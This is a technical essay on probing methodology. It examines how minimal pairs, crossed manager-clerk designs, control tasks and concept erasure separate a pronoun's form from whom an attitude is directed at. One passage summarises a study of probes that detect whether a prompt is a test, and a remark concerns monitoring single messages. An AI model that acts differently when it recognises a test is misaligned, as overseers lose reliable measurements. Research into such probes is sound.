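*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that a model gives each person and their attributes the same abstract tag, a "binding ID". To answer a question about Anna, the model would retrieve the attribute with Anna's tag. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) identifies a part of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which people and attributes appear. Changing this part changed which attribute the model assigned to whom.

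Order alone works poorly in long texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question about who loves what. With 20 statements, position explained the answers at the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. There the models also used the word in the question to find its partner, or a direct pointer to the answer. The paper calls this pointer a "reflexive mechanism", which is unrelated to reflexive pronouns.

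These studies cover links between names and things like foods and boxes, so applying them to "Anna blamed herself" is an extrapolation. If a model treated "herself" in the same way, the word would probably receive Anna's tag, "first person mentioned", while "Ben" in "Anna blamed Ben" would receive the tag "second person mentioned". A linear probe could then separate the two sentences by reading only the object's tag. It would misclassify "Ben said that Anna blamed him", where the object (Ben) is mentioned first and the holder (Anna) second. Order of mention is therefore another cue that a probe could use instead of comparing holder and object, and models are known to encode it.

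The best evidence that models compare two people comes from Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes at the ends of the sentences. While the model processed one character's description, its activations also contained the previous character's trait, in a largely separate set of directions. They call the two sets of directions the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The slots also appeared in conversations, and characters described as the user or the assistant were represented like any others.

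The researchers also asked the model whether any neighbouring characters in a list had opposite traits, when none did. They then changed the prior-entity slot so that it contained the opposite of the current character's trait. The model became more likely to report a conflict when they made this change at the input to the MLP layers, but not when they changed what attention read from those positions. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the MLP layers combine the two slots to detect the conflict. This kind of operation could produce m, although the model was comparing traits, not checking whether two expressions referred to one person.

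When the same model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, replacing the information in the prior-entity slot had almost no effect on its answer, although a probe could read the trait there. Many models also did poorly on sentences in which two people share one object, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Open-weight models often performed near chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly got them right. "Anna blames and Ben defends Carla" has the same structure, so a probe on an open-weight model might find the wrong holder because the model fails to track who did what.

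### Why a stronger probe does not help

An obvious response to the exclusive-or problem is to use a probe that can solve it. A hidden layer with two units is enough. Let x be 1 if the holder is Anna and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the object is Anna and 0 otherwise. A linear operation can extract both numbers from a role-filler representation. The probe then computes

max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x),

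which is 0 when Anna has both roles or neither and 1 when she has exactly one. With Anna and Ben as the only people, this classifies all four sentences correctly.

But the probe has now made the comparison itself. It would succeed even if the model had only stored the two people and never compared them. The same problem arises if a researcher runs separate linear probes for the subject and the object and checks whether their answers match. With the accuracies for EmbeddingGemma, both answers would be right for at least 99.7% of the test sentences, but this would still not show that the model represents whether subject and object are the same.

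Testing on new sentences does not expose the problem, because the probe has learned a correct rule that also works on new text. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can reveal a probe that memorises words, but this one does not rely on memorising them.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and labels. A weak probe underestimates it, so they argue that researchers should always use the strongest one they can get. On this view, the sum p(holder) + q(object) does contain the answer, since knowing who the holder and object are is enough to tell whether they are the same.

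This is right about information, but it makes it too easy for a probe to succeed. Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. The sentence "Anna blamed herself" already shows whom Anna blamed, so a powerful enough probe could get the answer from the text without any language model. They acknowledge that this casts doubt on probing and call for a more formal definition of how easily information can be extracted. To tell whether a model has compared holder and object, we need to know how easily a probe can extract the answer from its activations.

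They also propose measuring "gain", which is the information in the full activation minus the information in a reduced version, such as the identity of the word alone. For BERT, a language model from 2018, the gain was small. In labelling grammatical relations such as subject and object, the full activations contained at most 12% more information than the reduced version. In a dataset where the reflexive alone determines the label, the gain at the object word is zero for any probe.

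A nonlinear probe is still useful alongside a linear one. If it succeeds on new people while the linear probe stays near chance, the activation probably contains both the holder and the object, but no common direction that marks them as the same. If both probes succeed, such a direction exists, but the researcher still has to find out whether it came from comparing the holder with the object or from a cue.

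## Why do minimal pairs reduce the confound but not remove it?

The usual way to stop a probe from using a cue is to put the cue into both classes. The sentences in the minimal pair "Anna blamed herself" / "Anna blamed him" have the same holder, verb, tense, topic and number of words. A dataset of such pairs contains each verb equally often in self-directed and other-directed sentences, so a probe that detects only the verb has an AUC of 0.5, compared with 0.85 on Haspelmath's unmatched German examples.

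Sion (2026) states this protection as a small theorem in *Before the Choice*. If a decoder receives only information identical in both members of a pair, it must give both the same answer. The correct answers differ, so it gets at most one right, and its accuracy over balanced pairs cannot exceed 50%. This holds for every cue the two sentences share, including cues the researcher has never thought of. Minimal pairs are therefore a large improvement over unmatched text, where the researcher has to think of each cue and rule it out separately.

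The theorem does not cover the word that differs. In the pair "Anna blamed herself" and "Anna blamed him", that word is both the grammatical form and the only evidence of whom Anna blamed.

This confound was not a problem in older work on grammar. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* gives the example "The teacher who met the students is smart", in which researchers replace "is" with "are" and check which verb the model assigns a higher probability. A model misled by the nearby "students" would assign a higher probability to "are". This test doesn't involve training a classifier, which could learn to tell "is" from "are". When researchers train a probe on such pairs, the probe can learn to detect the altered word.

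### What remains in the difference

Each activation in a pair consists of a part that both sentences share and a part that depends on the altered word. For pair number i, the shared part cancels when we subtract one activation from the other:

h_i(self) − h_i(other) = o + f + e_i.

Here o is the object part, the effect of the holder and the object being the same person. The form part f is the effect of having "herself" instead of "him". The remainder e_i is noise specific to the pair, such as a peculiarity of "herself" after "blamed" that doesn't occur after "forgave". The difference-in-means direction for n pairs is the average of these differences:

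v = o + f + (e_1 + … + e_n)/n.

If the noise terms are independent and have standard deviation s, their average over n pairs has standard deviation s/√n. With 100 pairs, the noise is a tenth of its original size. But o and f are the same in every pair, so averaging doesn't change either. Adding pairs makes the estimate of o + f more precise but doesn't help determine how much of it is due to the object.

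A two-dimensional example shows what this can do to a probe. Suppose the object contributes +1 to the first number of an activation if the attitude is self-directed and −1 if it is not. The form contributes +3 to the second number if the sentence contains a reflexive and −3 if it doesn't. The paired sentences then lie at (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Their difference is (2, 6), which points in the same direction as (1, 3). With v = (1, 3) and a threshold of zero, the probe gives these scores:

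| Sentence | Activation | Score v·h | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna blamed herself" | (1, 3) | 10 | self-directed |
| "Anna blamed him" | (−1, −3) | −10 | other-directed |
| "Anna held nobody but Anna responsible" | (1, −3) | −8 | other-directed (wrong) |
| "Anna warned Ben about himself" | (−1, 3) | 8 | self-directed (wrong) |

The probe is right about every paired sentence and wrong about both of the others. The wrong scores are almost as far from zero as the correct ones, so the probe wouldn't even appear uncertain. (Dividing by the length of v, as the definition of a projection requires, turns −8 into about −2.5 and changes no sign.)

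The sizes 1 and 3 are invented. If the object contributes ±a and the form ±b, a self-directed sentence without a reflexive scores a² − b², so the probe classifies it correctly whenever a is larger than b. Minimal pairs may therefore produce a probe that also works well on other sentences. But paired data can't show whether it does, because object and form always vary together in the pairs.

Fitting the probe instead of subtracting averages does not solve this. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions ranging from the mean difference to a covariance-adjusted direction, which gives less weight to features that vary a lot within a class. In the example, if the object and the form vary independently within a class, with standard deviations s_o and s_f, the adjusted weights are proportional to 1/s_o² and 3/s_f². The sentence without a reflexive then gets a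 positive score only if s_f is more than three times s_o. But the form seems likely to vary less than the object, since "herself" is the same word every time while blame comes in many kinds and degrees. The adjustment would then make the probe rely even more on the form.

### Traces of the altered word

The problem is most obvious when researchers read the activation at the altered word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) derives vectors for concepts from pairs such as "a chef is happy" / "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects for each concept. Every sentence ends in the word that names the concept, so the average difference mixes the effect of the word "happy" with any effect of someone being happy. This matters little for making a model's output happier, but it matters more if the vector is supposed to show how the model represents happiness.

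Reading the activation at a later token, such as the full stop or the reply position, does not remove the confound, because attention carries information about the altered word to later tokens. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, measured how much of a single digit remains at the end of a prompt. From 77 arithmetic word problems, Merin made sets of ten copies that differed only in the last digit of one number. One probe used the difference between each copy's activation and the average for its set. At the last token of prompts for problems not seen in training, it identified the digit in 79% to 88% of cases on average in three models and in 92% to 97% in a fourth, where guessing would score 10%.

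In Ouro-1.4B, one of the four models, a probe could also read a number (78% to 97%) or a colour word (99% to 100%) in an added sentence that was irrelevant to the problem. Every token that Merin altered left a trace of this kind. Applying this result to pronouns is an extrapolation, but there is no apparent reason why "herself" should leave less of a trace than a colour word.

When the probe saw one prompt at a time, as in most probing studies, it identified the digit in only 12% to 27% of cases. Even with about 45,000 training questions, the best result was 52%. The digit's trace is small compared with the differences between word problems, so it is hard to find in varied text. Subtracting the average of each set removes those differences. For attitudes, pairing likewise makes faint traces of both the object and "-self" easier to find.

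The same gap matters for monitoring a model, because a user's message arrives without a partner to subtract. Merin notes that the paired probe needs all ten versions of a question, so it can show that the information is present but cannot decode a new prompt. Even a probe that always ranks the two members of a pair correctly may be of little use on single messages, because the shared part of the activation no longer cancels.

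There is no guarantee that the pronoun's effect will be gone at a later position. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, in standard models with randomly chosen starting weights, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, both before and after training. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and never found two prompts with the same activation. However, the theorem doesn't establish how large the differences are or whether a linear probe could detect them. The pronoun's effect at the reply position could still be negligible in practice, so someone has to measure it.

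Ferrara measured this effect in three models by projecting matched first-person and third-person sentences on a pain direction. The projection separated the two persons with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86 when the sentences were about pain. For control sentences the AUC was 0.58 to 0.63, which Ferrara attributes to the pronoun alone. The form therefore had a modest but real effect on this direction. The controls could underestimate that effect, because the pronoun may matter more in a sentence about pain. A chat model presumably responds differently to "I am in pain" and "she is in pain", and this difference is presumably smaller for neutral sentences.

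A trace at a later token may also have no effect on the answer. Merin tested this with questions that require an intermediate step, such as finding the country of a city before naming that country's capital. In the later layers of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe at the last token identified the country in 92% to 100% of cases, but replacing the entire activation at that token did not change the model's answer.

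### What else changes with the pronoun

So far f has stood for the effect of the pronoun, but it really contains everything other than the object that changes in the same way in each pair. Replacing "herself" with "him" also brings in a second person, who is a man, and whom the text has not identified. Some of this is easy to repair with a sentence of context:

"Anna and Ben missed the train. Anna blamed herself / him."

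Both versions now involve two people, and both pronouns have a clear referent. The researcher can mention Ben first in half of the pairs so that the order of the names does not reveal the object.

Plausibility is harder to control. In Haspelmath's German counts, reflexives were rare after "hate" and common after "defend". If English is similar, "hated herself" is the less expected member of its pair and "defended herself" is the more expected one. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so their activations are likely to reflect how surprising a word was. In a dataset with both kinds of verb, this effect changes sign from pair to pair and mostly averages out. But researchers who study hostile attitudes use verbs like "hate", "despise" and "attack". With these verbs, the self-directed version is nearly always the more surprising one, so the effect of surprise becomes part of v.

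Emotional tone also changes with the object, even when nearly all the words stay the same. In one control, Tagliabue and colleagues turned users' insults into self-insults. The average score on their pain axis fell from between +0.25 and +0.70, depending on the category of message, to between −0.15 and +0.19. The score fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, and the drop removed about half of the rise above neutral messages.

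They conclude that the axis does not respond to the wording alone. This seems right, because the redirected messages reuse most of the words. But they note that users who berate themselves may seem to be suffering, and that a suffering user lowers the score on this axis by itself. The fall could therefore come from the new target of the attitude, the change from "you" to "I", or the impression that the user is unhappy. The remaining half of the rise may well come from the words.

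Minimal pairs also leave out sentences that have no suitable partner. Excluding verbs like "behave" restricts the result to verbs that allow both reflexive and non-reflexive objects. A more serious loss is self-directed attitudes expressed without a reflexive, such as "I hate what I have become" or "Ben was full of self-loathing". These sentences have no reflexive to replace with another pronoun, so they rarely end up in a dataset of minimal pairs, yet they would show whether a probe depends on the reflexive.

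### Splitting pairs between training and test data

Pairs can also distort a probe's score if the researcher assigns sentences to the training and test data at random. Suppose "Anna blamed herself for the delay" is in the training data and "Anna blamed him for the delay" is in the test data. Anna and the delay then appear in training with the label "self-directed". With 200 training sentences and several thousand numbers in each activation, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, so it may learn to associate the delay with self-blame. The test sentence is also about the delay but has the opposite label, so the probe is likely to get it wrong for a reason unrelated to blame.

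Researchers who study brain scans have met the same problem. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, describe an experiment with two conditions, A and B, in four runs. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second, whatever the condition. A and B both average 15, so a conventional comparison correctly finds no difference.

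Suppose a classifier trains on three runs and predicts the fourth, in which A came first. In the training runs, A came first once and second twice, so its average is 16.7, compared with 13.3 for B. The classifier learns that A has the higher values. In the test run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0% instead of the expected 50%.

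In other cases the overlap can raise the score. If several versions of a story have the same label and appear on both sides of the split, the probe can recognise the story. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) examines this problem in recordings of brain activity, where researchers had tested decoders on stimuli that also occurred in training. It proposes testing each trained decoder on both repeated and new stimuli and using the difference to measure the bias.

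For attitudes, the simplest precaution is to keep all versions of a story, including both members of a pair, on the same side of the split. Görgen and colleagues also recommend running the complete analysis on artificial data that contain only one variable of the design. For instance, a researcher could replace each activation with a code for the story it came from. The story doesn't predict the label in a paired dataset, so an accuracy far from 50% would reveal a fault in the procedure.

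### Evidence from paired designs

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, examined how changing a statement's wording or polarity affects probes. They tested 16 models, with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of one harmful and one safe statement. A mixed set of 622 pairs contains both negations and rewordings, such as a stereotype about women as leaders paired with the statement that women lead effectively in many fields. In each of another 625 pairs, one statement is the negation of the other.

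In the second set, "not" occurs in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only this word would reach an AUC of about 0.53. The harmful label is close to an exclusive-or of derogatory content and negation, since a statement is harmful if it makes a derogatory claim without "not" or negates a benign one. A linear probe therefore needs a signal that combines the derogatory content with the negation. This makes the set a much harder test than pairs in which one class always contains the cue.

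The researchers trained the probe without the labels "harmful" and "safe". Each statement appeared once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No", and the probe learned to give the two versions confident, opposite scores. The researchers then checked whether these scores separated harmful from safe statements. Across both sets of pairs, models with at least 2 billion parameters reached 75% accuracy in only 28% of their layers, and smaller models did so in 1.6%.

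Sadiekh and colleagues also measured how consistent the scores were within a pair. One measure, the contradiction index, is high if the probe agrees with both a statement and its opposite. In the larger models, this index differed by only 0.073 on average between the mixed set and the negation set, but by 0.322 when they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A second measure differed by 0.030 and 0.274 in the same two comparisons. They conclude that the measures respond to meaning and not to surface patterns.

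The small effect of the wording supports this conclusion, although the comparison left out cases in which the probe barely separated the statements. The large effect of replacing "not" with "ttt" is weaker evidence, because the replacement removes both the word and the negation, and a change to either could affect the probe's output. Replacing "herself" with "ttt" would have the same weakness, because it would remove the sentence's object along with the reflexive.

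Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, used pairs in which two people swap roles. One of their examples has four versions:

- "The doctor treated the lawyer."
- "The lawyer was treated by the doctor."
- "The doctor was treated by the lawyer."
- "The lawyer treated the doctor."

The doctor acts in the first two sentences and is acted on in the others, and comes first once in each role, so the order of the nouns does not reveal the role. The main dataset has 2,400 sentences about three pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger). A linear probe at the last token of each sentence classified whether a given person was the one who acted. In three models with 12 or 27 billion parameters, its accuracy was 97.5% to 98.9% when the training and test sentences were about the same two people.

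When the researchers trained the probe on two of the pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to about 28%, well below chance. They attribute this to the probing setup, because it happened with every part of the activation they tried. A partial explanation is that a sentence about a driver and a passenger doesn't indicate which of them the label refers to, but this would account for a score near 50%, not 28%. At the token for the person in question, the probe did somewhat better on new people (59% to 64%). But a random projection of the activations to 16 dimensions reached 58% to 71% there, so this is weak evidence that the probe had found a general representation of who acts.

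The result shows that a large number of pairs can be misleading. The noise in v shrinks with the square root of n only if the pairs are independent, and 2,400 sentences about the same three pairs of people are far from independent. A study of blame that used only Anna and Ben could similarly report 98% accuracy for a probe that fails on Carla and David.

Sion shows both how much pairing can achieve and how much work it takes. It tested whether Gemma-4-31B-it, before choosing between two paths in a maze described in text, represents where the rejected path would have led. In the first version of the maze, there were only two states at the relevant step, one on each path. A probe seemed to find the state on the rejected path, getting both members right in 69% of pairs. But a control that identified the state on the *chosen* path and then picked the other one was right in 82%. The probe could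 therefore have reached its score without any information about the rejected path.

Sion then built pairs that excluded this explanation. The rejected path now had two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the second maze in each pair swapped them. The chosen path and the available labels stayed the same. These pairs still contained shortcuts at first, because how often a label occurred in the text indicated which continuation led to the reward. Sion removed this cue at one step of the maze, found it again at the next, and lengthened the dead ends until the counts matched.

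The probe compared the activation just before the model's answer with the activations at the two candidate labels. Its accuracy depended on where the swapped lines were:

| Test | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected path, swapped lines after the labels | 52.1% | 50% |
| Rejected path, swapped lines before the labels | 70.3% | 50% |
| Continuation of the chosen path | 75.6% | 50% |
| First state on the chosen path, among twelve candidates | 88.6% | 8.3% |

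If the swapped lines come after the labels, the model processes the labels first, so the activations there were bit-for-bit identical in both mazes. The probe did no better than chance (p = 0.18), but it succeeded on the chosen path, so it was not too weak to find anything at all. With the swapped lines before the labels, the activations at the labels could differ, and the 70.3% accuracy has more than one possible explanation. Sion treats all these results, which come from a single model, as exploratory.

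The study also found a statistical problem that applies to any paired design. Sion had planned to count a pair as a success if the probe got both members right, and to compare the success rate with 25%, the rate for two independent guesses. But a probe may tend to give opposite answers to the two members. When it does, it gets both right half the time, even if it assigns the answers at random. In simulations of such a probe, the planned test produced a false positive every time. Sion therefore scored each member separately against 50% and calculated significance from the averages of related mazes.

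Sion claims only that a paired design excludes the explanation it was built to exclude. In the maze, the labels could stay the same while what was true of them changed. The pair "Anna blamed herself" / "Anna blamed him" doesn't allow this, because changing whom Anna blames requires changing the pronoun. To keep the pronoun the same, a researcher would have to use the rest of the text to change whom it refers to, as in "Anna thought that she was useless", where "she" can be Anna or another woman.

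## Which designs separate form from object better?

The phrase "the manager" refers to different people in different companies, so a researcher can keep a sentence about blame the same and change who is blamed by editing the sentence before it.

### A balanced set without reflexives

Two contexts and two sentences about blame give four texts:

| Context | Sentence | Whom Anna blames |
|---|---|---|
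| "Anna is the manager and Ben is the clerk." | "Anna blamed the manager." | herself |
| "Anna is the manager and Ben is the clerk." | "Anna blamed the clerk." | Ben |
| "Ben is the manager and Anna is the clerk." | "Anna blamed the manager." | Ben |
| "Ben is the manager and Anna is the clerk." | "Anna blamed the clerk." | herself |

The two texts that end in "Anna blamed the manager" contain the same words in a different order, but only one is self-directed. The same is true of the two that end in "Anna blamed the clerk". Every word is therefore equally frequent in both classes, so a classifier that only counts words gets exactly half of the texts right. Each complete sentence also occurs once in each class. To predict the label, a reader has to work out who "the manager" or "the clerk" is.

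Small changes can remove this balance. If the second context were "Anna is the clerk and Ben is the manager", Anna would blame the role mentioned first in every self-directed text and the role mentioned second in all the others. Models encode order of mention, so a probe could use it. Swapping the names instead of the roles avoids the problem.

The label is an exclusive or of context and description, so a linear probe can only beat an AUC of 0.5 if the model has computed something from both. But Anna is the holder in all four texts, so the probe only has to detect whether the object is Anna. Adding the four texts in which Ben blames keeps the words balanced, and a linear probe then needs a signal that marks holder and object as the same person.

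A high score would still have several explanations. In the self-directed texts, the two words that the second sentence repeats (for example, "Anna" and "manager") appear in the same clause of the context. A model could detect that they occurred together without identifying Anna as the manager. The context "Anna phoned the manager and Ben phoned the clerk" tests this, because the two words still share a clause but Anna is no longer the manager.

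The self-directed sentences are also odd. Someone who knew that Anna was the manager would normally say "Anna blamed herself", so the model may process the sentence as if the company had a second manager, which would make the label wrong. Even if the model reads the sentence as intended, every self-directed text is odd in this way and none of the others are, so a probe could detect the oddness instead. This worry is realistic because *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that linear probes trained to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences also responded to how acceptable a sentence was in other ways, although grammaticality remained the stronger signal.

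A researcher can ask the model whom Anna blamed and discard any set of four in which it gets an answer wrong. Adding the same sentence to every text, such as "The inquiry asked whether the manager or the clerk was at fault," may also help. A description then sounds more natural because the inquiry's question was about roles.

Finally, the probe may detect any match between the subject and the description, whether or not the sentence expresses an attitude. Replacing "blamed" with "stood beside" tests this. Nobody can stand beside herself, so if the probe still gives "Anna stood beside the manager" a high score when Anna is the manager, it is responding to the match alone. Anna can photograph herself, however, so a high score with "photographed" would suggest that the probe detects anything a person does to herself, not just self-blame.

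### Training on one form and testing on another

Researchers who prefer natural sentences can train on ordinary pronouns and keep the other forms for testing:

1. Train the probe on pairs such as "Anna blamed herself" / "Anna blamed him".
2. Fix its weights and threshold.
3. Test it on sentences about new people that express the object differently, for example the manager-clerk set, or "Ben was full of self-loathing" with a partner such as "Ben was full of loathing for his brother".
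4. Repeat the procedure with the training and test forms exchanged.

A probe that depends on the reflexive fails in the third step, as the probe with weights (1, 3) would have done.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, carried out such a test on a different question. Earlier studies had trained probes to tell whether a prompt was a test of the model or an ordinary request. But test prompts usually look like tests, with multiple-choice options or a fixed template. Devbunova therefore crossed the two properties, using exam questions, ordinary user requests, the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational test, and user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind as a test:

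| Training data | Exam questions | Dialogue openings from a test | User requests | User requests rewritten as exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and user requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe is nearly perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but its accuracy averaged over all four kinds is 51%. It had learned to recognise the layout. Length and tone don't seem to explain the result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the training prompts, and rewriting user requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

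Training on all four kinds raised the average accuracy to 98%, but this does not show that the second probe detects testing as such. Both kinds of "ordinary" prompt came from the same collection of user conversations, so the probe could have learned to detect that source. It was also trained on all four kinds, so its score is weaker evidence than success on an unfamiliar form would be. A crossed dataset is good for training a probe, but testing the probe requires a form missing from the training data.

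Failure on a new form doesn't prove that the probe relied on the old one. The new sentences might shift all scores up or down, which would lower accuracy but leave the AUC high, so researchers should report both. The model might also represent the object along a different direction for each form. A probe can also succeed on a new form by using some other cue that both forms share. For example, "Anna blamed herself" and "Ben was full of self-loathing" each involve a single person and suggest guilt.

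### Measuring what the form contributes

Another approach is to let form affect the score and measure how much. The simplest form-only baseline is to apply the trained probe to neutral sentences with the same pronouns, such as "Anna photographed herself" and "Anna photographed him". If the AUC is 0.95 for blame and 0.94 for photographing, the result for blame is not evidence that the probe detects anything about attitudes.

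To estimate what remains, one can subtract one difference from another. If s is the average projection on the probe's direction, then

D = [s(blamed herself) − s(blamed him)] − [s(photographed herself) − s(photographed him)].

The first bracket contains the effect of the pronoun, the effect of subject and object being the same person, and anything specific to self-blame. The second bracket contains the first two. If these two effects are equally large after both verbs, they cancel, and D measures what is specific to self-blame.

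This may subtract too much. A probe that detected that the subject and object are the same person would also respond to "Anna photographed herself", so D could be zero even though the probe had not relied on the pronoun. To isolate the word, a researcher needs sentences in which the reflexive is not the object, such as "The minister himself phoned Ben". Even then, the word has a different function, so its effect may differ.

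Subtracting projections is better than subtracting AUCs, because the AUC changes little once two classes are well separated. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, Ferrara's AUCs for first-person against third-person sentences can be converted into differences between average scores. These differences are 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations for pain and 0.3 to 0.5 for the controls. The pronoun alone therefore seems to account for about a fifth to two fifths of the effect, unless it matters more in sentences about pain.

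Some researchers subtract the form from the activations instead. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends predicting each activation from features of the format, subtracting the prediction, and training a new probe on the remainder. In that study, a probe could perfectly distinguish types of reasoning using only the format of the input. But the dataset a task came from could explain nearly all the variance in the activations, so the subtraction might also have removed information about reasoning. The study therefore also recommends building tasks with identical formats, which for attitudes means something like the manager-clerk set.

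### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang use their control tasks, in which every word has a random label, to calculate a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For parts of speech, the linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common way to keep a network from memorising its training data, did not reliably help.

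Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to extract from the first layer. In a study of self-blame, the best-scoring layer could likewise be the one where "herself" is easiest to recognise.

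Control tasks do not transfer well to attitudes, however. In a dataset of reflexives and plain pronouns, the word for the object determines the real label just as it determines the random one. The two tasks then have the same structure, so selectivity should be close to zero, which is a useful warning about the dataset. In the manager-clerk set, no single word determines the real label, so a control task that gives "manager" one label and "clerk" the other is much easier than the real task. A probe could have negative selectivity there even if it correctly detected whom Anna blamed.

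Pimentel and colleagues object to the method more generally because the control task is unlike natural language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task gives each word one fixed label, so a lookup table solves it as well as possible. They also ask why a probe should be bad at memorising, since people learn much of their language by memorising words.

The control score depends on how easily word identity can be recovered from the model, as well as on how much the probe can memorise. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The linear probe's accuracy on the random tags fell from 48.8% with the real model to 35.8% with the copy, and accuracy for a probe with hidden layers fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

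They also tested a method that trains a prefix for the model's input instead of a separate classifier. It had the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, which suggests that it learned the most by itself. But on the random copy, it tagged real parts of speech with only 13.1% accuracy, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag, which suggests the opposite.

Control tasks help compare probes of different sizes on the same activations, but they cannot show when a probe has learned to detect the reflexive.

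### Static word embeddings as a baseline

A static word embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence. To use it as a baseline, a researcher replaces each activation with the static vector of the object word, or with the average vector of all words in the text, and retrains the probe. If the score barely changes, the probe can reach about the same score without anything the model computed from the context.

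This baseline would be nearly perfect on pairs of "herself" and "him", but it must fail on the manager-clerk set, where the paired texts contain the same words and so have the same average vector. A probe on the model's activations that succeeds on that set has therefore used more than the identity of the words.

BERT's measured advantage depends on which embedding it is compared with. Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT gave more information about parts of speech than fastText, a set of pretrained static embeddings, in only five of eleven languages. In English, it reduced the remaining uncertainty from 0.39 to 0.23 bits. Against a cruder baseline, which starts with a random vector for each word and learns the rest from the training data, the reduction was more than twice as large, from 0.64 to 0.23 bits.

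For Basque, fastText even did slightly better than BERT. This should be impossible in theory, since BERT's activations also contain the word's identity. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data. A small gap between a model and its static baseline is therefore hard to interpret, whichever scores higher.

Static embeddings also contain no information about word order. A probe that beats them could still be using the order of mention, the position of a word or how surprising it was.

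### Erasing the form

If the form is a nuisance, one might try to delete it from the activations and see whether a probe can still find the object. *LEACE* (2023) proves when such a deletion is complete. No linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. Equivalently, none of the numbers in the activation may covary with the label. (The proof covers the usual convex measures of error.)

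The method first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. It then removes the part that covaries with the label and reverses the rescaling:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − mean).

W is the whitening step, W⁺ reverses it, and P selects the part that covaries with the label. Among all linear edits that achieve the goal, this one changes the activations least on average.

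Earlier methods relied on trained classifiers. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until a new classifier fails. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes R-LACE as training a linear predictor and a limited projection against each other until the predictor can no longer recover the concept.

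All of these methods can also erase information about the object, because they remove whatever is linearly related to the form. Suppose again that the object contributes ±1 to one number in the activation and the form ±3 to another. If form and object agree in 95% of the texts, and both values of each are equally common, their correlation is 0.9. LEACE sets the second number to zero. It also subtracts from the first number the part that covaries with the form:

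| Texts | Object's contribution before | Object's contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| Form and object agree (95%) | ±1 | ±0.1 |
| Form and object disagree (5%) | ±1 | ±1.9 |

Noise in real activations would easily hide an object contribution of 0.1. In minimal pairs, form and object are perfectly correlated, so erasing the form direction removes the object's contribution entirely. A crossed design makes them uncorrelated, which leaves the object's contribution unchanged after erasure. Researchers should therefore estimate the form direction on crossed data. If they use ordinary text, an object probe may fail only because the erasure removed the object information too.

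*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports this kind of damage in practice. Erasing objects and styles noticeably degraded other concepts, even though the method included a term meant to preserve them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer method, SPLINCE, which erases one label while keeping the covariance between the activations and another label. This would protect the object, but when form and object are correlated in the data, it would also preserve the part of the difference between objects that came from the form.

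Erasure can also remove too little. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the label, and that equal averages do not guarantee an AUC of 0.5. For example, if three texts of one class score −1, −1 and 2 and all texts of the other class score 0, both classes average 0 but the AUC is 1/3. Later layers could also copy the form again from the word, which remains in the text. *LEACE* addresses this with "concept scrubbing", which repeats the erasure at every layer.

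### Testing what the model uses

None of these methods shows whether the model uses the information the probe detects. That requires changing the activations and predicting a specific effect on the output.

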